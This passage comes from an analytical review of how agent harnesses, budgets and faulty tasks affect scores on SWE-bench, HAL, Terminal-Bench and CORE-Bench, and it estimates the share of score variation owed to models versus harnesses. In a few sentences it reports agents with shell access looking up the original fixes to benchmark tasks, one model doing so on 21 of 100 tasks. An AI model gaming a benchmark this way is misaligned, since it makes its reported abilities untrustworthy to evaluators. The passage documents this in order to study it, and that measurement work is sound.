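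Other models move much less. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a page on a site that collects published results, has a table from February 2026 with five models that have scores in all three of its harnesses:

| Model | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 79.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0 | 68.4 | 74.6 | 7.6 |
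| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 4.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2 | 70.4 | 70.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6 | 71.1 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

The harness changed Sonnet 4.5's score a lot but Opus 4.5's hardly at all, so a conclusion about how much the harness matters would depend on which model was tested.

Future AGI's *Coding Agent Harness Benchmarks*, a vendor's overview, summarises an August 2026 experiment called *Same Model, Different Harness*, which changed only part of a harness. The researchers made the harness shorten old tool results as the context filled up and intervene when the agent repeated itself or stalled. On 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the number of complete solutions rose from 43 to 72. Three other models also improved without any retuning. However, the researchers had deliberately restricted the context window, which makes good management of the history more valuable than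 it would be with a larger one.

A frequently cited pair of Grok 4 scores is not reliable evidence of a harness effect. Zhang and colleagues list the model at 58.6% in SWE-agent and 72–75% in the harness of its developer, xAI. The lower figure matches the one on Vals AI's results page *Grok 4*, which doesn't name a harness. The higher one circulated as a leak before the model's launch in July 2025. TestingCatalog's *Grok 4 benchmarks leak with 45% score on Humanity Last Exam* attributes it to Grok 4 Code and raises the possibility that the leaked numbers were placeholders. Grok 4 and Grok 4 Code were separate models, according to Geekflare's *Grok 4 and Grok 4 Code Spotted Ahead of Official Launch*. xAI does not appear to have published the higher figure, so the gap of roughly 15 points may be between two different models.

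### What changes along with the harness

When two organisations publish scores for the same model, the harness is rarely the only difference. Scale AI's results for GPT-5 show how much the budget might matter. At the launch of SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5 solved 23.3% of the tasks in SWE-agent. In October 2025, after the earlier cap was removed, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* listed it at 36.3%, with unlimited cost and up to 250 turns. The current leaderboard has it at 41.8%. The model and harness are nominally the same each time, yet the scores span more than 18 points. Reasoning effort may account for part of this, since the later entries specify high effort and the launch figure doesn't.

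Scale's leaderboard still mixes results from different conditions. Some rows limit the agent to 50 turns and others to 250, and the five newest models ran in mini-SWE-agent instead of SWE-agent. Joobandi gives neither a budget nor the number of attempts per task, as Future AGI points out. The number of attempts can matter too, since Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* reports a gain of 3–8% from combining several. In the same post, the company attributed scores on SWE-bench Verified largely to the model.

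Different teams can also get different scores from the same model in the same harness. CAIS's scores for the GPT-5.4 models in Codex are 0.3 to 3.7 points below OpenAI's. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Joobandi reports 46.5% in Codex, while Morph gives 56.4% as the score in OpenAI's harness. If that harness was also Codex, the two scores differ by 9.9 points for the same model and harness.

A harness can also affect how easily an agent finds the original developers' fix, which has often been published. CAIS found agents with shell access looking up these fixes, so it blocked the routes it knew of. Morph cites a March 2026 bug report that Opus 4.6 looked up fixes on 21 of 100 tasks in mini-SWE-agent. Such lookups could help explain why GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% in Scale's mini-SWE-agent runs, almost 9 points higher than in CAIS's Terminus-2 runs, even though both harnesses rely on the command line. But Morph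 notes that Scale has not disclosed whether its runs used a corrected version.

The choice of tasks matters less when only a few are missing. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they don't run reliably on its machines. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, it calculates that this would change GPT-5 mini's score by 0.1 points. Simultaneous changes are a harder problem. The same page reports that scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits together in February 2026, but the totals don't show how much of the rise came from the harness.

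Companies also choose which comparisons to publish. Augment Code's agent came first in Augment Code's test, and Morph's figures for its search tool show a gain for every model. Neither result is necessarily wrong, but a company has little reason to advertise a test that its product lost. Phrases like "up to 15 points" are also selective, because they give only the largest change for any model.

Even a perfectly controlled pair has a limitation. In the notation of the previous section, the difference between harnesses A and B for model m is

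yₘA − yₘB = (βA − βB) + (γₘA − γₘB) + noise

A comparison that uses only one model can't separate the main effects in the first bracket from the interaction in the second, so its estimate can be far from the average across models. In CAIS's results, Codex's advantage averages 10.4 points across three models, but it is 4.2 points with GPT-5.4 and 14.7 with nano.

Morph reports that adding its search tool, WarpGrep, raised every model's score by 2.1 to 2.2 points, so the gain hardly depended on the model. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless cite WarpGrep as a visible case of interaction between model and harness, because adding it reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Opus 4.6. Gains that similar can reverse two models only if their scores were already within a tenth of a point of each other, or if only one of them was given the tool. WarpGrep also contains a trained model, so some of the gain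 comes from a second model.

### Why a range is not a variance share

Zhang and colleagues compare the gap between two harnesses with the spread between models in one harness on SWE-bench Pro. Six leading models span 4.9 points in Scale's harness, from 41.0% to 45.9%, while Opus 4.5's score differs by 9.5 points between Scale's harness and Claude Code. They conclude that the ratio of harness variance to model variance (HV/MV) is at least about 2 for these results.

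The conclusion depends on the doubtful 55.4%. With that score, the variance of Opus 4.5's two results is nearly 10 times the variance of the six models' scores. With Augment Code's 49.75% for the same product, the ratio is 1.6, which is below the supposed minimum. The conclusion also depends on the choice of models, since scores range from 1.5% to 45.9% across all 20 that Scale ran in SWE-agent.

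The range also depends on how many harnesses someone tries, because adding one can widen the range but never narrow it. If scores in different harnesses followed a normal distribution with a fixed variance, the expected range would be 1.1 standard deviations for two harnesses, 1.7 for three and 3.1 for ten.

Across the five models in Wizwand's table, the model accounts for 66% of the variation in scores, the harness for 16% and the interaction between them for 19%, with HV/MV at about 0.4. Ranges from the same table can be misleading. Sonnet 4.5's scores span 7.6 points across harnesses, the same as the spread among the five models in SWE-agent, which makes the harness look as important as the model.

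CAIS's table of GPT-5.4 models gives a very different split, with 30% for the model, 59% for the harness and 11% for the interaction. In both tables, the interaction share includes run-to-run variation because each cell has only one score. The difference between the tables is unsurprising, since CAIS compared a bare command line with a native harness, using three models from one developer, while Wizwand's harnesses are all general-purpose research tools and its models come from four developers.

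### Faulty tasks and small gaps

All these comparisons assume that a passed test means a solved task. OpenAI audited both benchmarks in 2026 and found many tasks for which this isn't true.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, 16% of the whole benchmark. In one task, the tests import a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. The audit did not cover the rest of the benchmark, so the true number of faulty tasks may be higher.

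OpenAI's July audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covered SWE-bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement five months earlier. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents under human supervision then judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks to be broken, and a separate group of engineers put the number at 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

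If every agent failed the broken tasks, those tasks would do little harm to a comparison of harnesses, because they would shrink every gap by the same factor. With 30% of tasks impossible, a 3-point gap on the sound tasks would appear as 2.1 points overall.

But agents do pass some of the broken tasks. According to OpenAI, the top score on SWE-bench Pro is 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. OpenAI counts only 482 to 531 tasks as sound, so the top agent must have passed at least 56 broken ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a co-creator of SWE-bench put the top score at 93.9% in a Hacker News discussion. An agent with that score must have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty tasks.

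An agent can pass a broken task for reasons mostly unrelated to the quality of its work. Some tests in SWE-bench Pro are too lenient and accept incomplete fixes. The agents' review found this to be the main fault in 4.1% of tasks (30 tasks), and engineers put it at 9.4% (69 tasks). A harness that lets the model stop early isn't penalized on these tasks. Other tests check for details that the task doesn't state, and a harness that shows the model more of the surrounding code may help it guess them. The gap between Auggie and Claude Code is only about 15 tasks, so the broken tasks could account for all of it or could be hiding a larger one. They are a less plausible explanation for the 107-task gap between Terminus-2 and Codex with GPT-5.4 nano. For broken tasks to produce that gap on their own, nano would have to pass about half of them in Codex and fail those same tasks in Terminus-2.

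Models have also seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of original fixes from SWE-bench Verified. This is a bigger problem for comparing models than for comparing harnesses, because a model's training is the same in every harness. It can still hide differences between harnesses, since a model that has memorized which line to change doesn't need good search tools.

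If evaluators kept a result for each task, they could rescore old runs on only the sound tasks to measure how much the faulty ones affect a particular score gap. According to Morph, Scale released a validated set of 642 public tasks in September 2026. That is 89 fewer than the original set, although OpenAI had marked at least 200 tasks as broken.

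## Leaderboards that run models in more than one harness

When different organisations run the same model, their budgets and settings usually differ along with the harness. A leaderboard can avoid this by running many models in several harnesses under its own conditions. A team at Princeton built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) partly for this purpose. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) describe its first results in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which they released in October 2025 and published at ICLR 2026. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 rollouts (attempts by an agent at a task) that cost about $40,000 in total. Earlier work had tested four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

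### Which harnesses HAL compares

The leaderboard runs on the HAL harness, an evaluation harness that starts agents on virtual machines, logs every model call and adds up the cost. The agent harnesses are separate and plug into it. Most come from earlier research and target a single benchmark, but the team also built a generalist harness on smolagents that uses the same tools and prompts for every benchmark.

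| Benchmark | Kind of task | Harnesses with usable results in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | Using websites | Browser-Use, SeeAct |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing papers | CORE-Agent, generalist |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing GitHub issues | SWE-agent, generalist |
| TAU-bench Airline | Customer service | Generalist |
| AssistantBench | Web research | Browser-Use |
| GAIA | Web search and reasoning | Open Deep Research |
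| ScienceAgentBench | Data analysis | SAB Self-Debug |
| SciCode | Scientific algorithms | SciCode Tool Calling |
| USACO | Competitive programming | USACO Episodic + Semantic |

The paper can compare harnesses on only three benchmarks. It would have included a fourth, TAU-bench, but the prompt in that benchmark's specialised harness contained real benchmark tasks among its worked examples. The team found the leak in the logs after paying for the runs and threw out the results. If they hadn't read the logs, they could have mistaken the effect of the leak for an effect of the harness.

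The leaderboard has since grown to 26,597 rollouts, according to its website, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. The site also includes results for the generalist harness on GAIA and for a SciCode harness that uses no tools.

### Gaps between HAL's harnesses

SWE-agent beat the generalist harness in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, and CORE-Agent beat it in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard. Each benchmark has 12 comparisons for nine models because three models ran at two levels of reasoning effort. If two harnesses were equally good, a given one would win at least 11 of 12 comparisons by luck about 0.3% of the time, and at least 9 of 12 about 7% of the time. The CORE-Agent result is therefore weak evidence, especially since two effort levels of one model aren't independent tests. The generalist harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

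On GAIA, the generalist harness holds the top three places on HAL's website, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 74.5%. Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion that generalist harnesses sacrifice substantial accuracy therefore doesn't hold on every benchmark. They could not have found this exception because the GAIA runs in their paper used only Open Deep Research.

On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which hints that the best harness depends on the model. Kapoor and colleagues use this benchmark to show how much a harness can affect cost. GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577 and scored two points lower. But the two runs differ in both model and harness, so the ninefold difference in cost can't be attributed to the harness alone.

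Two much larger gaps on SWE-bench Verified Mini are sometimes attributed to HAL. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reportedly scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the generalist harness, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Sonnet 4.5 isn't one of the HAL paper's nine models, and the paper's main text gives no score for GPT-5 on this benchmark. The HAL website confirms only Sonnet 4.5's 68%. If the other three scores are right, each gap is 17 of the benchmark's 50 tasks, or about five standard errors by Wang's rule of thumb, which would be far too large for chance. Both gaps are best left out of any estimate of the harness effect until someone traces the scores to a published run.

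Some apparent interactions in HAL's data may be software faults. Kapoor and colleagues report that several harnesses broke for o3 and o4-mini because OpenAI removed a setting for these models that the harnesses sent with every request. A library that HAL relied on initially lacked support for GPT-5's reasoning. AssistantBench's instructions are to return a blank answer if the agent can't find the information, but the harness's instructions are to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models then submitted their explanation for giving up as the answer, which lowered their scores. The team fixed many such faults, but any that remain and affect only some of the models would count as interaction in an analysis of variance.

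### Claude Code on CORE-Bench

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the HAL team, found the leaderboard's most striking harness effect. In late November 2025, HAL published results for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard using CORE-Agent, its usual harness for this benchmark. Carlini then told the team that a harness built on Claude Code scored far higher. The team spent three days checking his results, and Kapoor announced the outcome on 3 December in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

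The announcement combined a better harness with corrected grading. The benchmark has 45 tasks, so the two contributions can be counted:

| Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard | Score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, automatic grading | at most 51.1% | at most 23 |
| Claude Code, automatic grading | 77.8% | 35 |
| Claude Code, manual grading | 95.5% | 43 |

The first row is an upper limit because the best CORE-Agent result on the website is 51.1%, by Claude Opus 4.1. Changing the harness therefore raised the score by at least 12 tasks, or 27 points. This is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Manual grading added another 8 tasks, or 18 points. Comparing the 95.5% with a CORE-Agent score would be misleading, because the website shows a manual score only for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, and the same grading errors may have lowered CORE-Agent scores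 too.

Claude Code did not help every Claude model this much. HAL's page for the harness, *Claude Code*, lists four models on this benchmark, with Opus 4.5 first, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 62.2%, Sonnet 4 at 46.7% and Opus 4.1 at 42.2%. Opus 4.1 solved 19 tasks in Claude Code and 23 in CORE-Agent. The four-task loss could easily be chance, particularly because 51.1% was the best of many results in CORE-Agent and may be partly luck. But the gain from switching to Claude Code was at least 16 tasks larger for Opus 4.5 than for Opus 4.1, and the standard error of that difference is between 4 and 5 tasks, so the effect of the harness most likely depends on the model.

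In CORE-Agent, the new model did no better than its predecessor and left about half the benchmark unsolved, but in a different harness it beat its predecessor and solved more of the benchmark. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by members of the team and others, uses the benchmark as a case study of what to do once accuracy is close to its ceiling.

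HAL has paused adding new models while its team works on measuring how reliable agents are. The newest models on its *CORE-Agent* page date from November 2025, so its results provide little evidence of how much harnesses matter for 2026 models.

### A regression on HAL's scores

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) used HAL's public results for 18 models to examine whether models or harnesses explain more of the variation between agents. They call the work a first pass. Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the data analysis under their direction.

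They start with a regression that contains neither models nor harnesses:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × ln(cost) + d(benchmark) + error

Here p is an agent's accuracy on a benchmark, so the left side is its score in log-odds. Cost is the total price of the model calls, and d is a separate constant for each benchmark, because some are harder than others. R-squared is the fraction of the variation in scores that a regression accounts for, and the adjusted version penalizes each additional term, because even a meaningless one improves the fit a little. This regression has an adjusted R-squared of 0.519, so cost and benchmark together account for roughly half of the variation.

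Next, Gundlach and colleagues fit the regression again with a constant for each model and recorded how much the adjusted R-squared rose. They then replaced the model constants with a constant for each harness and compared the two increases. The harness constants produced the larger increase, although the paper shows the sizes only in a chart. The results were similar when they added both sets one after the other, in either order. They conclude that harnesses explain more of the variation in their data than models do.

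This finding is weaker than it sounds, partly because most of the harnesses ran on only one benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues added the benchmark constants first to avoid crediting a harness for an easy benchmark. But CORE-Agent's constant still only has to fit results on CORE-Bench, and SWE-agent's only those on SWE-bench, while a model's constant has to fit its results on every benchmark. If a model is excellent at coding and poor at browsing, its constant can only capture the average, and the rest counts as error. The regression therefore attributes benchmark-specific effects to harnesses but not to models.

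Cost causes another problem, because it depends on both the model and the harness. Suppose one model scores 50% at a cost of $400 and another scores 30% at $40, a difference of 0.85 in log-odds. If the log-odds of success across the data set tend to rise by 0.85 for each tenfold increase in cost, the cost term accounts for the whole difference, and the two model constants come out equal even though the expensive model is better. In HAL, the price of input tokens alone differs by a factor of 150 between Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the cost term could absorb a lot of the difference between models. It also absorbs some of the difference between harnesses, since some use far more tokens than others, and the published results don't show which of the two is reduced more.

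Holding cost fixed makes sense for a buyer who wants the most accuracy for a given amount of money, and Gundlach and colleagues state their main finding in terms of "price-performance". But it doesn't show how much of a benchmark score comes from the model.

They also report that changing the harness can cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100 in the strongest cases. They estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold per year, so a 100-fold reduction would equal about two years of progress. The comparison uses the best accuracy that any model reaches in each harness at each cost, so the model may change along with the harness. On SciCode, for example, HAL's website shows the same 9.2% score for o3 in the tool-calling harness and o4-mini in the harness without tools, but the first run cost $111.11 and the second $1.74.

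The analysis is more informative where it compares the same model across harnesses. On ScienceAgentBench, every model cost less to run and was more accurate in the specialised harness than in the generalist one. On GAIA, switching to Open Deep Research helped some models and hurt others, and any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their relative order. Across all benchmarks, harness changes that affected models fairly uniformly were about as common as changes whose effect depended on the model.

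Gundlach and colleagues also found that models that ranked higher in CORE-Agent tended to rank lower in Claude Code. However, HAL lists only four models in Claude Code, and two random orderings of four models have a negative rank correlation (Kendall's tau) 37.5% of the time.

### Harness effects on Terminal-Bench 2.0

The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard has more harnesses per model because anyone can submit an agent. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, a submission must attempt every task five times and may not change the time limits or the available processors and memory. These rules remove some of the budget differences that make SWE-bench Pro scores hard to compare.

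*How good is your harness?* (2026), an ICML workshop paper, uses this leaderboard to divide the variation in scores between models and harnesses. It reports that picking the best harness improves scores about as much as picking the best model, and that some harnesses work better with certain models. The first result compares extremes, so it is useful to someone who can choose freely from the leaderboard, but it doesn't measure how much of the overall variation comes from models or harnesses.

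The survey also finds large gaps between harnesses, mostly well beyond the leaderboard's standard errors. But according to the survey, the score also depends on the model, because agents in the terminal still rely on its ability to plan, write code and debug. Zhang and colleagues cite a smaller gap, in which changing the harness raised a fixed model's score from 69.7% to 77.0%.

Some of the harness effect on Terminal-Bench comes from differences in speed. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an audit of the benchmark, found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks and corrected them in version 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking of the 19 tested agents hardly changed. On the corrected version, moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus-2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. The gap closed when the auditors gave each task a larger budget, and they concluded that Terminus-2 had run out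 of time on tasks the model could solve. Under fixed time limits, like those on the official leaderboard, this slowness appears as lower harness quality in a statistical analysis. That is appropriate for a user with a deadline but misleading for someone who wants to know what the model can do.

### Separate abilities for models and harnesses

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, analyse individual tasks instead of total scores. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that places students and exam questions on a common scale. In its simplest form, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. Ge and colleagues replace the student with an agent and split its ability into two parts:

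log-odds that model m in harness h solves task j = θₘ + φₕ − bⱼ

Here θₘ is the ability of the model, φₕ is the ability of the harness and bⱼ is the difficulty of the task. There is no interaction term, so a harness adds the same amount to every model's log-odds.

For example, Claude Opus 4.5 has an estimated ability of 2.61, the harness ForgeCode has 0.77, and the harness Claude Code has −0.71. On a task of difficulty 1, the formula gives Opus 4.5 a 91% chance of success in ForgeCode and a 71% chance in Claude Code.

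Ge and colleagues estimated the abilities and difficulties from public records of which agents solved which tasks. A program searches for the values that make these results most probable, while keeping estimates based on few results from becoming too extreme. The data came from four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, which asks agents to make programs run faster. Ge and colleagues left out agents that used several models or an undisclosed one. In their data, SWE-bench Pro and GSO each use one harness for all models, so the estimated differences between harnesses have to come from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0.

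The formula was tested by hiding all the results of some model-harness pairs and predicting them from the rest of the data. Each hidden pair's model and harness still appeared in the remaining data, but never together. The predictions were scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success was given a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

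| Prediction based on | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| How often other agents solved the task | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model ability, harness ability and task difficulty | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| A separate ability for each pair, with the hidden results included | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The formula comes close to the bottom row, which serves as an upper limit. Ge and colleagues take this as support for their view that model and harness abilities simply add together. But much of the accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are easy, since the top row reaches about 0.85 without using any information about the agent. The increase from there to 0.93 comes from the model and harness combined. Ge and colleagues don't report results for model ability alone on this test, so it isn't clear how much the harness term adds.

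AUC also barely changes with how the two abilities are combined. In a related test on SWE-bench Verified, adding them gave an AUC of 0.939. Using only the larger one gave 0.937, even though this assumes that the weaker component makes no difference. Letting some models benefit more than others from a good harness also gave 0.939. That is mild evidence against this simple kind of interaction, but it can't rule out the uneven effects that *How good is your harness?* reports for Terminal-Bench 2.0.

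For 30 hidden pairs on SWE-bench Verified, the predicted ability was off by 0.79 on average. If the formula predicts a 50% chance of solving a task, an error of that size means the true chance is about 31% or 69%. The error is also as large as ForgeCode's entire estimated ability. The formula is good at predicting which tasks a new pair will probably solve, but it is too imprecise to settle a close comparison between harnesses.

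As with variance shares, the comparison between models and harnesses depends on the choice of models. Across all models, the estimated abilities range from −5.0 for GPT-3.5 to 3.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a span of 8.7. Harnesses span 4.4, or 2.6 without the lowest one, a retrieval system called RAG. By this measure, models matter much more than harnesses when all models are included, but the 15 best models span only 2.0, less than the harnesses do even without RAG.

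### What a partly filled grid cannot separate

Ge and colleagues warn that many of their harness estimates are unreliable because 46 of the 72 harnesses appear only once. Leaderboards in general lack results for most combinations of model, harness and benchmark. This can leave two effects confounded, meaning that the available results aren't enough to separate them, and more runs of the same combinations don't help.

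In the HAL paper, every USACO run used the same harness, so low scores could mean either that the benchmark is hard or that the harness is poor. The scores can't separate the two explanations, because raising the harness's ability and the difficulty of all the tasks by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. Adding a second harness can show which of the two does better on that benchmark, but not which is better in general. For example, HAL has results for Claude Code only on CORE-Bench Hard, where it holds the top two places. Ge and colleagues' list places it 65th of 72, based only on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Opus 4.5 did better in several other harnesses than in Claude Code. Both results may be right for their benchmarks.

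If a company submits its harness with a single model, the result shows how well the pair works. The harness's estimated ability then combines its general quality, how well it suits that model, and the luck of the run. Ge and colleagues noticed that harnesses which appear once with a capable model tend to have high estimates. We would expect this if the estimates include some of the model's strength, although strong teams may also choose strong models.

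**One harness with one developer's models.** A made-up example with percentage scores shows the difficulty:

| | General harness | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Claude model | 50 | 60 | not run |
| A GPT model | 50 | not run | 60 |

The four known scores fit two explanations perfectly. Both native harnesses could be 10 points better than the general one for any model, in which case the two missing scores would be 60. Or each native harness could help only its own developer's models, in which case the missing scores might be 50 or lower. Fitting a formula without an interaction term always yields the first explanation, because such a formula can't represent the second.

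Without the general harness, the two remaining scores of 60 could come from equally good models in equally good harnesses, or from a much better Claude model in a much worse harness. Running both models in the general harness makes it possible to compare them, provided that it suits both equally well. Mixing native harnesses with a few shared ones therefore gives useful comparisons only to the extent that this assumption holds.

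Terminal-Bench 2.0's creators ran every model in the same harness, Terminus-2. To check their method, Ge and colleagues estimated the models' abilities from these runs alone and found a correlation of 0.974 with the estimates from all the data. However, the full data contain only 112 model-harness pairs for 38 models, or about three harnesses per model, including Terminus-2. The two sets of estimates therefore share much of their data and would agree fairly well even if the interaction between models and harnesses were large. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of harnesses per model may explain the high correlation.

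The missing pairs are also not a random selection, because people who submit an agent choose its model and have little reason to submit a pair that did badly in their own tests. If submitters tend to choose pairs that fit well, an additive formula will count some of this fit as harness ability and predict too high a score for pairs nobody submitted. Ge and colleagues' test on hidden pairs can't detect this, because somebody had chosen to run every hidden pair. They also caution that model and harness abilities may stop being additive as developers train more models alongside specialised harnesses. Finding out how a model performs in a harness its developer would never choose requires running that pair.

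## Whether model rankings hold when the harness changes

A leaderboard with many missing model-harness pairs can still rank models usefully if their order in one harness predicts their order in another, but sometimes it doesn't. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), four models each handled 156 banking cases in five harnesses. On compliance with the conduct rules, qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first of the four in a harness with a reviewer step (93.6% of cases correct) and last in a harness where it had to search for the policy (82.1%). This reversal is uncertain because the confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlap, and a single example can't show how often rankings change.

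In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Michael Hardy, Ruhana Azam and colleagues at Stanford and the University of Illinois estimate how well model rankings hold across harnesses on all nine HAL benchmarks. They use pass-or-fail results from 29,923 rollouts, with 54 models and 13 harnesses, and count the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.

### Signal and error

Their method is generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on measuring behaviour. The analyst first decides what to rank and over which conditions the ranking should hold. For an exam, this could mean ranking students across different questions and examiners. Differences between students that persist across those conditions are signal, and anything that would reorder the students when the conditions change is error. Reliability is the signal variance divided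 by the sum of the signal and error variances, so it lies between 0 and 1.

The harness is part of the test conditions when a benchmark ranks models, but part of what is being tested when it ranks complete systems.

Hardy and colleagues start from a log-odds formula like that of Ge and colleagues and add an interaction for each pair of its terms (model and task, model and harness, task and harness). They treat every effect as a random draw from a normal distribution and estimate the variance of each kind. The reliability of a model ranking is then

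reliability = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₜ/nₜ + σ²ₘₕ/nₕ + σ²ₑ/(nₜnₕ))

- σ²ₘ is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses.
- σ²ₘₜ is the interaction of model and task: some models are better at some tasks.
- σ²ₘₕ is the interaction of model and harness.
- σ²ₑ is everything left over, including the luck of a single run.
- nₜ and nₕ are the numbers of tasks and harnesses.

The main effect of the harness cancels when all the models run in the same harnesses. If a harness adds 0.5 to every model's log-odds, the difference between any two models stays the same, and so does their order. The interaction between model and harness doesn't cancel and can change the order, because a harness helps some models more than others. If one model runs only in a good harness and another only in a poor one, the main effect can change their order too.

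Adding tasks shrinks every error term except σ²ₘₕ/nₕ, the variance of the interaction between model and harness divided by the number of harnesses. If the model variance is 1 and the interaction variance is 0.5, reliability with one harness can't exceed 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67 however many tasks are added, because extra tasks only make the estimate of each model's performance in that harness more precise. Using four harnesses raises the limit to 1/(1 + 0.5/4) = 0.89.

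The limit on reliability also depends on which models are compared. If the models differ less, with a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, reliability is at most 0.33 with one harness and 0.67 with four. Hardy and colleagues warn that their results apply to the models and harnesses in their data, and that low reliability may mean only that the models are too similar for the benchmark to separate.

### Reliability on the nine benchmarks

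The table gives their estimates, which are medians from a Bayesian analysis.

| Benchmark | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models with endless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
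| USACO | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

The benchmarks rank complete systems, each a model plus its harness, with a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994, but their reliability for ranking models alone ranges from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings most on TAU-bench, by about 0.10, and hardly at all on Online Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks.

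Hardy and colleagues also define inter-harness reliability, which measures how similarly two randomly drawn harnesses would rank the same models on the same tasks:

inter-harness reliability = (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₜ/nₜ) / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₜ/nₜ + σ²ₘₕ + σ²ₑ/nₜ)

The interaction of model and task counts as signal here because both harnesses run the same tasks. The estimates range from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947). Under the analysis's assumption of normal distributions, these estimates imply that two randomly chosen models keep their order when the harness changes about 55% of the time on Online Mind2Web, close to the 50% expected by chance, and 82% of the time on CORE-Bench Hard.

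Some pairs of models can change order even when the overall ranking is stable. On CORE-Bench Hard, switching to Claude Code helped Claude Opus 4.5 far more than Opus 4.1. But the benchmark's 34 models differ widely in accuracy, so most pairs are easy to rank in any harness, and few of the models ran in Claude Code.

SciCode's 0.811 also warrants caution because every model solves less than 10% of its tasks, a range where log-odds magnify small differences. Hardy and colleagues find lower reliability when they analyse the raw scores instead. They also find that scores are less reproducible than rankings on all nine benchmarks, since a harness that raises every model's score equally changes the scores but not the order.

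The reliability figures for ranking models appear to describe a ranking from a single harness, although every benchmark has two or three. If the number of harnesses, nₕ, is 1, the formulas for model-ranking reliability and inter-harness reliability have the same denominator, and inter-harness reliability should be slightly higher. It is slightly higher on eight of the nine benchmarks in the paper's table of averages. Using more harnesses would therefore make the rankings considerably more reliable. With unlimited tasks, a second harness would raise the limit on reliability from 0.153 to 0.27 on Online Mind2Web and from 0.552 to 0.71 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, provided that every model ran in both harnesses.

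### Changing which tasks an agent solves

Two harnesses can have the same average score but solve different tasks. On GAIA, for example, a harness that searches the web well but can't open spreadsheets might match one that opens spreadsheets but searches poorly. Hardy and colleagues looked for this pattern by fitting all nine benchmarks together. The table gives the standard deviation of each effect in log-odds.

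| Effect | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.78 | 0.52 to 1.07 |
| Harness | 0.79 | 0.06 to 1.74 |
| Model and harness | 0.36 | 0.05 to 0.61 |
| Model and task | 0.88 | 0.75 to 1.01 |
| Harness and task | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |

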